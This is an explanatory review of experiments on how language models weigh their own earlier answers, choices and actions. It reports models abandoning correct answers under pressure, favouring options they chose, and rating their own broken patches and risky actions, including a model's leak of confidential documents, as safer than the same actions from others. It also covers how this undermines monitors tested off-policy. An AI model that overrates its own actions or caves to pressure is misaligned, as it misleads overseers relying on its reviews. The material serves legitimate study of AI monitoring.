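The score of −0.300 reflects the second bias. With its answer hidden, Gemma lost far more confidence than it should have when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues also divided each actual change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The ratio averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and only 1.10 for agreeing advice. This ratio is unstable when the prescribed change is small, and it is undefined for a 50% adviser, whose advice should not change the model's confidence at all. The score is therefore a more reliable measure of the size of the error, but both measures show that Gemma overreacted to opposing advice.

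A larger run, with 10,000 questions per condition, measured how confident Gemma had to be to keep a hidden answer. Against advisers with 50, 60 and 70% accuracy, an ideal observer would keep any answer it held with confidence above 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. Gemma's switching rate fell below half only at confidences of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. It nearly always switched below these thresholds and seldom above them. Gemma usually abandoned an answer it held with 0.7 confidence even when the prompt described the disagreeing adviser as no better than chance.

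The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't quite fit the data, though, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma barely did.

Later studies confirm that models can give up their answers too easily. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, gave seven models exam questions on 57 subjects and kept the ones they answered correctly. They then showed each model an argument for a wrong option that a model had been instructed to write. The rate at which models abandoned their correct answers ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Some switching is reasonable if a model was unsure of its first answer. The study doesn't compare the models with an ideal observer to show how much, but no reasonable amount of doubt explains a rate of 97.3%.

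Models do not always overreact, however. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate each term in Bayes' rule and checked whether their final estimates followed from the others. The questions were about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The models changed their estimates too much in some cases and too little in others. They also moved further towards an outcome when the user predicted it than when a third party did. The adviser in the latitude quiz was a third party, so an objection from the user might have had a larger effect.

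In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found the opposite error. They gave nine models puzzles about invented things with made-up names. The puzzles had general rules with exceptions, and a new fact could overturn an earlier conclusion. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that defeated it. On one type of puzzle, GPT-5.1 revised only 3.5% of the conclusions that a new fact had overturned. In 95.4% of such cases, GPT-5-mini recognised that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right revised answer in only 20.3%.

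GPT-5.1 therefore gave up almost a quarter of its correct answers to bad arguments in one study and kept nearly all of its refuted conclusions in the other. One likely reason is that the latitude adviser and the exam arguments each gave a specific answer, whereas the model had to work out for itself what the puzzle facts implied. Failing to work that out is a reasoning error that need not involve commitment. Qwen3-32B's results fit this explanation. Without extended thinking, its accuracy was 67 points lower on defeating facts than on supporting ones, but with extended thinking it was only 1 point lower. Sadhu and colleagues also didn't test a version with the model's earlier answers hidden, so their results can't show whether those answers contributed.

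### How the two biases combine

An agent can normally see its earlier answers, so when someone objects, the two biases push its confidence in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a model with 0.75 confidence and a 70% adviser who disagrees, the ideal confidence after the objection is 0.56. Applying the average errors from the table gives about 0.26 when the model's answer is hidden and 0.65 when it is visible. The 0.65 is closer to the ideal only because one error offsets most of the other.

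The biases cancel out only when the agent receives an objection. An agent may take dozens of steps without receiving one, which is closer to the blank row, where nothing offsets the inflation. Fixing only one of the biases could also make matters worse. For example, if the coding agent couldn't see that it had picked plan A, it might drop a good plan as soon as a reviewer expressed a weak doubt.

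Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a few simple ingredients could predict Gemma's behaviour. They used SimpleQA, a set of hard trivia questions, with four options per question, and fitted a regression model. Its basic form is

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{prior} + \beta_2\,\text{advice} + \beta_3\,\text{shown}$$

where $c$ is the final confidence in the first answer, "prior" is the initial confidence, "advice" combines the adviser's accuracy with whether it agreed, and "shown" is 1 if the answer was visible and 0 if it was hidden. The estimate of $\beta_3$ was about 1.4. Seeing the answer therefore multiplied the odds that Gemma gave it by about four, which would take a confidence of 0.50 to 0.80. Gemma got only 40.5% of these questions right on its first attempt, so most of the answers it saw were wrong.

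The best version of the regression gave opposing and agreeing advice separate weights. Opposing advice had a weight of 3.1 when the answer was hidden and 2.8 when it was visible, only about a tenth lower. A visible answer raised Gemma's confidence without making it much less responsive to criticism. Gemma's apparent stubbornness is therefore mostly inflation, with little sign of resistance to correction as defined at the start. The regression also predicted Gemma's confidence and its changes of mind on multiple-choice maths problems, so the pattern is not limited to recalling facts.

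### Three control experiments

The researchers ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect.

To test whether Gemma simply copies the letter it sees without rereading the question, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. It must have reread the question, so blind copying can't be the whole explanation. But Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a trivial task. Copying may play a larger part when Gemma can't easily check an answer, such as the latitude of a small town.

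**Fictitious cities.** The bias doesn't depend on models trusting their context more than what they remember from training. The researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the first answer and the facts needed to check it were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias from the original experiment, but a figure caption calls the bias significantly smaller.

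To test whether any visible answer acts as an anchor, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. They conclude that the bias is a drive to stay consistent with one's own answers.

The last control matters most for this section's question, but the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt included no such remark about Gemma's own answer. That remark could have made Gemma trust the answer less, regardless of who had given it. For this experiment, the researchers also report only how often Gemma changed the answer, not how its confidence changed.

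Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a patch typically changed its code review ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Models were much more lenient when they had just written the patch themselves in the same conversation. The two results are compatible if a model favors an answer only when the answer appears in its own turn and the prompt doesn't credit it to anyone else.

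### Results for other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models. The table shows the results under opposing advice, where the models differed most. The last column gives the size of the change in confidence when the answer was hidden, relative to the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Score, answer hidden | Score, answer visible | Ratio to Bayes' rule |
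|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.338 | 0.007 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.312 | −0.250 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available | not available |

The larger Gemma behaved much like the smaller one, and its two errors almost exactly cancelled out on average. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o, so the researchers moved the two latitudes closer together. When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases if the answer was hidden and 0.7% if it was visible, so it favoured its own answer when the adviser expressed no view. When the adviser disagreed, it almost always changed its answer, whether or not that answer was visible. Engineers working with these models might therefore have thought GPT-4o too easily swayed and Gemma stubborn.

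GPT-4o's scores also show a problem with the measurement. At baseline, with the answer hidden and the advice blank, it scored −0.154 when it should have scored close to zero, so the second prompt must have lowered its confidence for some other reason. With the answer visible and the advice still blank, it scored 0.136. The effect of visibility is the difference between the two scores, about 0.29, which is roughly twice the 0.136 score alone.

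The researchers gave o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, only 150 questions per condition. OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for the model, so they could only count how often it changed its answer. Across all kinds of advice, it did so in 42.6% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when that answer was visible. Reasoning before answering evidently did not remove the bias in this model.

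The researchers could not properly analyse the fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. (The preprint calls it DeepSeek R1 in one place, but R1 is a different, much stronger model.) It did little better than chance on latitudes, so they asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It then changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so its results can't show whether seeing its earlier answer makes it less likely to change that answer when criticised.

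### Confidence or repetition?

In the second turn, Gemma's token-probability confidence is the chance that it will write the same letter again. That chance could rise because Gemma now assigns a higher probability to the answer being right, or because language models tend to repeat what is already in the text.

Some of the 0.21 rise in the latitude quiz may reflect a greater tendency to repeat an answer rather than a stronger belief in it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on 200 visual maths problems. The model reasned about and answered each problem several times, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer tokens rose almost to certainty, but accuracy did not improve. The experiment has no version with the earlier answers removed, so it can't separate their effect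 from that of the reasoning. The planted wrong answers show that repetition doesn't explain all of the rise in the quiz, but they don't show how much it does explain.

Researchers can separate agreeing with an answer from repeating it by asking the model whether its answer is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. When shown its own answers, the model endorsed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. It was less inclined to endorse wrong answers that the researchers supplied. This difference is consistent with a bias towards its own answers, but the model's own mistakes were also the wrong answers it had found most convincing, so it might have endorsed many of them whoever had written them.

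Even so, the model still found errors when it could see its answers. When it could answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected. Its stated confidence helped predict which wrong answers it would reject, but its original token probabilities did not. We therefore can't assume that stated confidence would also rise by about 0.2 when an answer is visible.

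Stated confidence alone may not show that a model changed its answer under pressure. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models that work with images sometimes abandoned a correct answer after receiving the same contradiction three times, yet reported almost the same confidence in their new answer.

### Newer models and harder tasks

The models in the latitude study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may depend less on who gave an answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models about moral dilemmas, then told each model that someone had previously chosen a position it did not favour. GPT-4o came to prefer that position in 91% of cases when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. In the five newer models, the gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was only 5 to 27 points,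 with the smallest gap in GPT-5.4.

The adopted positions could be hard to change. When Wang and Koch argued for the position a model had originally favoured, seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases. By then it made no difference whose position it was said to be. However, these are matters of opinion, and the models had never chosen the positions they defended.

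*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found an even smaller effect. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled in the prompt as the model's own than when it was labelled as another model's. In a related test on 34 versions, every model corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors were evidently too easy to spot for this test to show whether the label affects a model's willingness to correct them.

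Labeling an argument as a model's own can also make the model more likely to abandon its earlier answer. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told seven models that the models themselves had written the argument for the wrong option, all seven abandoned their correct answers more often, by 7.1 points on average. The models could not stay consistent with both their answer and their supposed argument, and the label made the argument more influential.

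Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested a more natural task, in which four models wrote drafts to meet checkable instructions. Each model then saw, in the same conversation, a correction that the researchers had verified. The models rejected 15.3% of good corrections to their own drafts, while fresh models that had not written the drafts rejected 20.4%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the data make a strong preference for one's own draft unlikely. A model may accept a correction it can check even when it would reject an adviser's unsupported claim.

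Results differ on puzzles that take longer to solve. *AhaPro* (2026) tested two Alibaba models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, on picture puzzles. When a model settled on a wrong solution, the researchers removed its earlier reasoning but kept the puzzle and a summary of the evidence against that solution. This made the models 31.7 and 38.6 percentage points less likely to keep the wrong solution, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. Removing the reasoning also caused new errors in cases where the models had been right. These results are based on 60 and 44 wrong solutions, and the removed text contained arguments as well as a commitment, so the effect can't be attributed to the commitment alone.

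A model's answer to one question can affect its answer to another. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a "Yes" or a "No" in the model's own turn, for example in reply to whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. Changing that single token shifted the second answer in all 22 open models tested. The second answer usually moved in the same direction as the first, but in some models, especially after instruction tuning, it often moved the other way. The main version of the test asked the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey. Part of the shift may have been sensible, since a person's first answer is fair evidence about their other opinions.

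For an agent, this kind of spillover could matter more than the original answer. If the coding agent wrongly decides early that two tables contain no duplicate records, that decision might affect its later judgments about backups and testing, even if nobody asks about duplicates again. This is a guess, because Armstrong's questions were short and unrelated to any task.

None of these experiments required a model to act on its answer and deal with the consequences. Gemma could switch from one latitude to another without having to undo anything, because nothing else depended on its answer. The coding agent, by contrast, has to delete scripts and reverse database changes when it abandons plan A.

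## Do models come to favour what they chose or argued for?

Language models tend to describe an option more favourably once they have chosen it, and their stated opinions shift towards the position of an essay they have just written. Some of this would happen without any commitment, because a model may choose the option it already liked, and any text in its context affects what it writes next. Researchers have had mixed success isolating the effect of choosing.

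These experiments measure models' opinions, mostly on questions with no right answer, rather than their confidence. A coding agent could come to like plan A more without becoming more confident that it will work.

### Judging candidates after a choice

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models for choice-supportive bias, the tendency to judge an option more favourably because one chose it. One agent read about two job candidates and picked one. Each candidate had three good, three bad and three neutral features, which the researchers reassigned at random before every run. A second agent then received both descriptions and the decision, and explained what each neutral feature meant for the candidate who had it. Neutral features had no obvious merit or fault, so any praise or criticism in the explanations came from the model.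 GPT-4o scored the explanations from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features negatively. Most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral features positively or close to neutrally. Llama 3.1 70B showed the least bias. The researchers found the same pattern in four other areas: life choices, personal preferences, public policy and healthcare. They also gave the hiring task to 284 people, nearly all university students or graduates, and many of the models showed less bias than these people.

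The experiment has no rating from before the choice, so it can't show that anyone's opinion changed. Random assignment makes the two candidates equally good on average, but it doesn't make the chosen and rejected candidates equally good, because the model sees the neutral features before it decides. Suppose a model regards "works from written plans" as slightly good (+1) and "settles things in meetings" as slightly bad (−1), and picks the candidate who works from plans 70% of the time. The average gap between chosen and rejected is then

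$$0.7 \times (+2) + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.8$$

even if choosing has no effect on the model's opinions. This is the artefact that Chen and Risen found in the human experiments. A candidate's good features could also make the neutral ones sound better, whether or not anyone has picked that candidate. The researchers could have avoided both problems by tossing a coin to decide which candidate to call the chosen one.

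One of their comparisons avoids them. They changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the second agent's prompt and left the rest of the experiment as it was. Any earlier liking for the chosen candidate should affect both versions equally.

| Who was judging | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, told the candidate "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| Model, told the candidate "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
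| People, judging their own choice | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.28 |

Adding "by you" widened the gap by 1.9 points. The second agent had not made the choice, so the comparison measures the effect of being told that it had. In the blind-choice experiment with holiday destinations, believing they had chosen was enough to shift people's ratings.

The statistics behind this comparison are weak. The score of 2.30 has a standard error of 2.09, which is larger than the increase of 1.20 after the wording changed. Zhuang and colleagues compare the chosen candidate with the rejected one under each wording, but they report no test comparing the two wordings. An agent that reads "chosen by you" may also take the request for an explanation as a request to defend the decision. It could then write a more favourable explanation without holding a more favourable opinion.

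The same researchers also adapted a memory experiment and ran it on 17 models. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, such as "very comfortable seats" or "unidentified rattling sound". The model then had to match features to options in the same conversation, with some new features mixed in. People tend to attribute good features to the options they chose. Most of the models did so too, even though the original descriptions were still in the context.

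Models in the GPT family assigned bad features to their chosen options more often than to the rejected ones, which is the opposite of what a bias toward their own choices would produce. They may simply have picked whichever options were most prominent in the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias in this task, and larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones in the same family.

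As immediate remedies, Zhuang and colleagues suggest using a larger model from the same family and removing subjective wording such as "by you" from prompts. Both would be hard to rely on with an agent. An agent's choice appears in its own turn of the conversation, which identifies the choice as the agent's even if the prompt never uses the word "you". *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes its method as the first aimed directly at the bias.

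### The Putin essays

The best-known experiment on this question borrows a method from research on cognitive dissonance. Psychologists ask people to write an essay that contradicts their own views, then measure whether those views have moved towards the essay's position. Their views usually shift more if they believe they freely agreed to write it. Someone who was ordered to write the essay can attribute it to the order, so the essay conflicts less with what they believe.

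In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o write about Vladimir Putin. In a first study of 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay for Putin, an essay against him, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers described the ratings as an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to answer from its broad knowledge instead of the essay. Its ratings still shifted strongly towards the view it had argued for.

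The second study, of 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. In half of them, the prompt instructed the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, the prompt told the model it could choose freely, but added that the researchers already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. Psychologists use the same wording to steer people while leaving them with a sense of choice.

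The table shows GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in each of the six groups of 150 conversations. Ratings are in standard deviations from the average across all 900 conversations.

| Essay | Ordered | Nominally chosen |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

When GPT-4o was told which essay to write, its average ratings after writing for Putin and after writing against him differed by 1.76 units. When it had a nominal choice, the gap was 2.32 units, about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues report these gaps as Cohen's *d* values of 3.23 without choice and 4.18 with it. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of ratings within each group.

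Choice strengthened the effects of the positive and negative essays about equally, by 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, when measured against the matching control groups. Without that comparison, choice raised the rating after a positive essay by 0.40 but lowered the rating after a negative one by only 0.17. These figures differ more because the wording that offered a choice also raised the ratings in the control group by about 0.10.

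### Why the effect of choice matters most

An essay praising Putin in a model's context makes further praise more likely. Lehr accepts this in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), saying that some movement towards the essay's view "does make sense". A pasted newspaper article might have a similar effect, so the overall shift in GPT-4o's ratings is poor evidence that the model's own commitment influenced it.

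The simple version of this explanation does not predict that the shift will depend on whether the prompt ordered the essay or offered a choice, because GPT-4o ended up with an essay on the same side either way. The extra 0.56 units in the choice condition, roughly a quarter of the total gap, are thus the part of the result that could reflect commitment. The other three quarters appeared without any choice, whereas people who are ordered to write an essay usually change their views little or not at all.

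Similarly, if the coding agent has written two pages in favour of plan A, those pages may improve its opinion of the plan no matter who asked for them. Only an effect larger than that of the same pages from a colleague would suggest that the agent favours plan A because it chose it.

Lehr and colleagues tested whether choice had an effect because GPT-4o wrote better essays when given one and then found its own arguments more persuasive. They had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

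The wording of the prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation. The prompt that offered a choice was also more polite, gave a reason for the request and mentioned both kinds of essay. With nine hundred conversations, the difference between the two prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but any of these features, or the choice itself, could have caused it. The control group's ratings also rose slightly after an essay on statistics, so the wording may have some influence of its own. Repeating the experiment with dozens of differently worded orders and invitations would show whether choice causes the difference.

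Comparing these effect sizes with the much smaller ones in human studies is unreliable, because *d* depends on how much ratings vary within each group. Human participants hold different political views, which increases that variation and reduces *d*. Each group here consisted of 150 conversations with the same model. Their ratings varied less than those of 150 people would, so the same movement on the rating scale produces a larger *d*.

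GPT-4o is also an old model, and Wang and Koch's results on moral dilemmas suggest that it is unusually sensitive to this kind of cue. The effect of choice in the Putin study could be smaller in models that companies use today.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected to the comparison with human psychology. They argue that everything a model writes depends on its context, so it makes no sense to treat the context as an alternative to some other explanation. An offer of choice is also just text in the context. Models often react strongly to trivial changes in a prompt, and those reactions can be explained without supposing that the model has a self.

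That is a good reply to the claim in *Kernels of Selfhood* that GPT-4o has developed an analogue of human selfhood. It matters less for confidence inflation, which doesn't require a self. An engineer who wants to correct the coding agent needs to know whether a recorded choice changes its later judgments, even if the cause is an ordinary response to text.

Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first Putin study three times, and each time either GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it in their message. They ran it once in the chat interface, once through the API, and once with the whole exchange in a single message that labelled who had written what. GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of the essay in every case, including when the user had supplied it.

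These results show that an essay can influence a model that didn't write it, which supports the view that most of the original shift came from exposure to the text. They don't explain the effect of choice, because the researchers repeated only the first study, which had no group that was ordered to write. The effect appeared with both kinds of author, but it may not be equally large with both.

According to the letter, a model does not even meaningfully distinguish its own text from text the user provided. But Kumaran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both found that models treated an answer differently depending on whose it appeared to be. The markers that separate turns are part of the context, so a model can respond to them as it does to any other text.

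In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as human. They had said that it mimics dissonance and that their results do not indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they believe invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter.

The two sides disagree partly because their main experiments varied different things. Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay, while the second Putin study varied whether the writer had a choice. Settling the matter would take an experiment that varies both. Commitment would be a poor explanation for the effect of choice on ratings if that effect were the same when the user supplied the essay, and a much better one if it appeared only when the model wrote the essay itself. Until then, it is reasonable to accept that exposure explains most of the shift and to treat the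 effect of choice as real for these prompts but unexplained.

### Choices made at random

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, removed the free-choice artefact by using random sampling to choose for two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options, sampling selected one, and the choice became part of the conversation. Shkolnikov later measured which option the model favoured as its answer, and it was the sampled option in about 99% of the branches (separate continuations of the same conversation).

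All the branches were identical until the sampling step, which is close to the ideal design for studying commitment. But the models were asked which option they had chosen, and the answer was in the transcript, so the 99% figure only shows that they read the record accurately. Testing whether they thought the chosen option was better than the other nine would have required asking them to rate all ten.

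The study is more informative about when a commitment begins. In another version, the prompt told the model to choose an option secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov then asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten and changed when the question was repeated. The model had not stored a choice that it could later report. Once a choice was in the context, its answers became stable. An agent that has privately reasoned its way to plan A is different, because its reasoning may remain in the context and record the choice.

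Shkolnikov also asked the models to explain their choices, and they gave reasons for whichever option sampling had selected, so those reasons can't have caused the selection. If an engineer asks the coding agent why it picked plan A, the agent may likewise give a reason that played no part in its decision. The explanation stays in the transcript, where the agent could later mistake it for independent support for the plan. Shkolnikov didn't measure whether such explanations raise a model's opinion of its choice, but the comparison would be simple to run.

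### When someone misreports the choice

The face experiment by Johansson and colleagues showed that people can come to prefer an option after someone misleads them into thinking they chose it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 15 models for the same weakness, known as choice blindness. Each model compared two chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger.

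Nine of the models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first picked reply B for trying to steer the discussion towards practical steps, and called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false message, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

Models can usually look up what they chose, so the version in which they gave only a letter and no reasons is more interesting. Four models accepted the false account significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every error, and one model did better without its earlier reasons. Wu concludes that some models were checking the false message against their own earlier explanation, while others probably reread the two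 replies.

Some agents might therefore be easier to mislead about their past decisions once a summary of their history has left out the reasons for those decisions, although Wu's conversations had only two turns and no summaries.

The models were also more likely to accept a false account of a weak preference. Wu counted a preference as weak when the model had picked the reply that human raters had rejected. This measures disagreement with people, and a model could disagree while being quite sure of its choice, so we can't conclude that low confidence made the models easier to mislead.

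Even when the models could see their earlier choice, they usually gave it up under mild pressure from a user. In another condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had picked but said that the other one was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu could analyse cleanly, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. The experiment has no version with the earlier choice hidden, so it can't show whether seeing the choice made the models slightly more resistant.

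### Is there one drive for consistency?

*Kernels of Selfhood* attributes GPT-4o's shifting opinions to something like the human drive for consistency. If all language models had such a drive, they should tend to act in line with their earlier actions. A model that had just refused a request, for example, should become more likely to refuse a related one.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models from three companies and found that an earlier refusal made later refusals more common in some model families and less common in others. The difference did not follow the models' size or general ability. These results do not fit a universal drive to repeat earlier behaviour. Jordan still interprets them as consistency with the earlier turn, because a refusal can be broad or narrow, and a narrow one leaves room for a different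 response later. That may be right, but an explanation that allows for both outcomes needs a way to predict which will occur.

The kind of question also matters. In another experiment, Wang and Koch reminded models of their own answers to moral dilemmas and then argued for a different position. When that position was one or two points away on a seven-point scale, the models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards it. When it was at least four points away, they moved only 7 to 24% of the way. Wang and Koch then tested four models on 17 factual questions, and distance no longer had a clear effect in three of the models. Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the wrong answers at all.

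A coding agent's opinion of plan A can involve both taste and fact. The plan's elegance is a matter of taste, and the agent's view of it might shift as GPT-4o's view of Putin did. Whether the plan will move every customer record without losing any is a factual question, even though nobody knows the answer yet. The experiments on opinions are a weaker guide to how the agent's estimate of success might shift, and an engineer would do better to ask for that estimate separately than to infer it from how favourably the agent describes its plan.

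## Do agents judge an action more favourably after taking it?

Language models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own than when they see the same action in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. Their March 2026 study is the closest test so far of what happens when an agent reviews its own work. In its coding tasks, the extra leniency went mainly to code that didn't work. The models gave ratings out of ten instead of probabilities, but a correctness rating for code serves much the same purpose as stated confidence.

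### Three ways to ask for a rating

The main coding experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model received a report and the relevant files, wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) in a single step, and later rated how correct the patch was. The project's tests showed whether it worked. Khullar and colleagues used only bugs that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. They report testing ten models across all their experiments, though the paper names eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.

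The model rates the patch in one of three formats. In the fresh-context format, a new conversation opens with a user turn that presents the patch as a proposal from an unnamed source. In the next-turn format, the patch appears in an assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

A model can rate its own work or somebody else's in any of these formats. In on-policy evaluation, it rates what it has just produced. In off-policy evaluation, it rates material from another model or a person, even if an experimenter has pasted that material into an assistant turn as if the model had written it. The difference matters to companies that use a model to monitor an agent's actions for mistakes and dangers. They often test monitors off-policy, on a fixed set of examples, and then use them on-policy to check an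 agent built on the same model.

### Working and broken patches

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked working patch has a higher rating than a randomly picked broken one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

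Ratings that separate the two groups perfectly have an AUROC of 1, and random ratings have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a model rates two working patches 9 and 7, and two broken ones 6 and 3. Both working patches are rated above both broken ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the model then raises the 6 to an 8, that broken patch is rated above the working patch with a 7. One of the four working-broken pairs is now in the wrong order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. If the model had instead added a point to every rating, the order would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 1.

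GPT-5's ratings of its own patches gave these results:

| Format | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | User turn of a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Next turn | Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | The reply that also contains the rating | 0.89 |

GPT-5 put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in 100 in the next turn and 11 in 100 in the same turn. General leniency can't explain this, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the AUROC. The ratings of broken patches rose much more than those of working patches. Part of the difference may arise because the scale stops at 10, so a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Whatever the reason, a company that merges every patch rated 7 or higher would merge more broken patches.

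The 0.99 is very high for ratings based on reading code, and it may not hold for harder reviews. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent, built on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. That study measured something different, but it suggests that even a good reviewer with no stake in the code misses many bugs. When a fresh review is unreliable, self-attribution can't reduce accuracy as much.

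A second coding test used only patches with a known security flaw, so approving one was always a mistake. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work.

### Risky actions on a computer

Khullar and colleagues found the same bias when models rated the risk of actions on a computer, such as handling email or responding to system notices. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), the mean risk rating across 65 high-risk scenarios fell from 82 out of 100 to 61 when the action appeared in the model's previous turn. The drop was smaller, at 15.6 points, when the action and the rating shared a turn, the format in which the bias was largest for code.

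In a simulation of a model handling a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were a tenth to a fifth as common.

Two features of the computer tests make the size of the effect uncertain. The fresh-context question was about an action the model might take, while the other formats asked about an action already taken. That difference alone could lower a rating, and asking about an action someone else had already taken would show by how much. The researchers also left out cases where a model denied taking the action or replaced it with a safer one. The model may have been most critical of the action in those cases, so including them could make the average drop smaller.

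### What brings the bias on

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, and found that ratings rose most when the same model wrote and rated the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5 patches that the researchers presented as Sonnet's own, the AUROC was 0.99 in both the next-turn and same-turn formats. If the follow-up question simply led to more favourable ratings than the fresh-context question, it should have done so for every model's patches. The ratings therefore depend on some difference between a model's own text and another's, which the researchers did not identify.

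A company that tests its monitor on another model's patches could easily miss the problem. It would measure an AUROC of 0.99 and use that result to choose a threshold for blocking bad patches. The monitor would then block fewer bad patches than the company expected when judging patches written by its own model.

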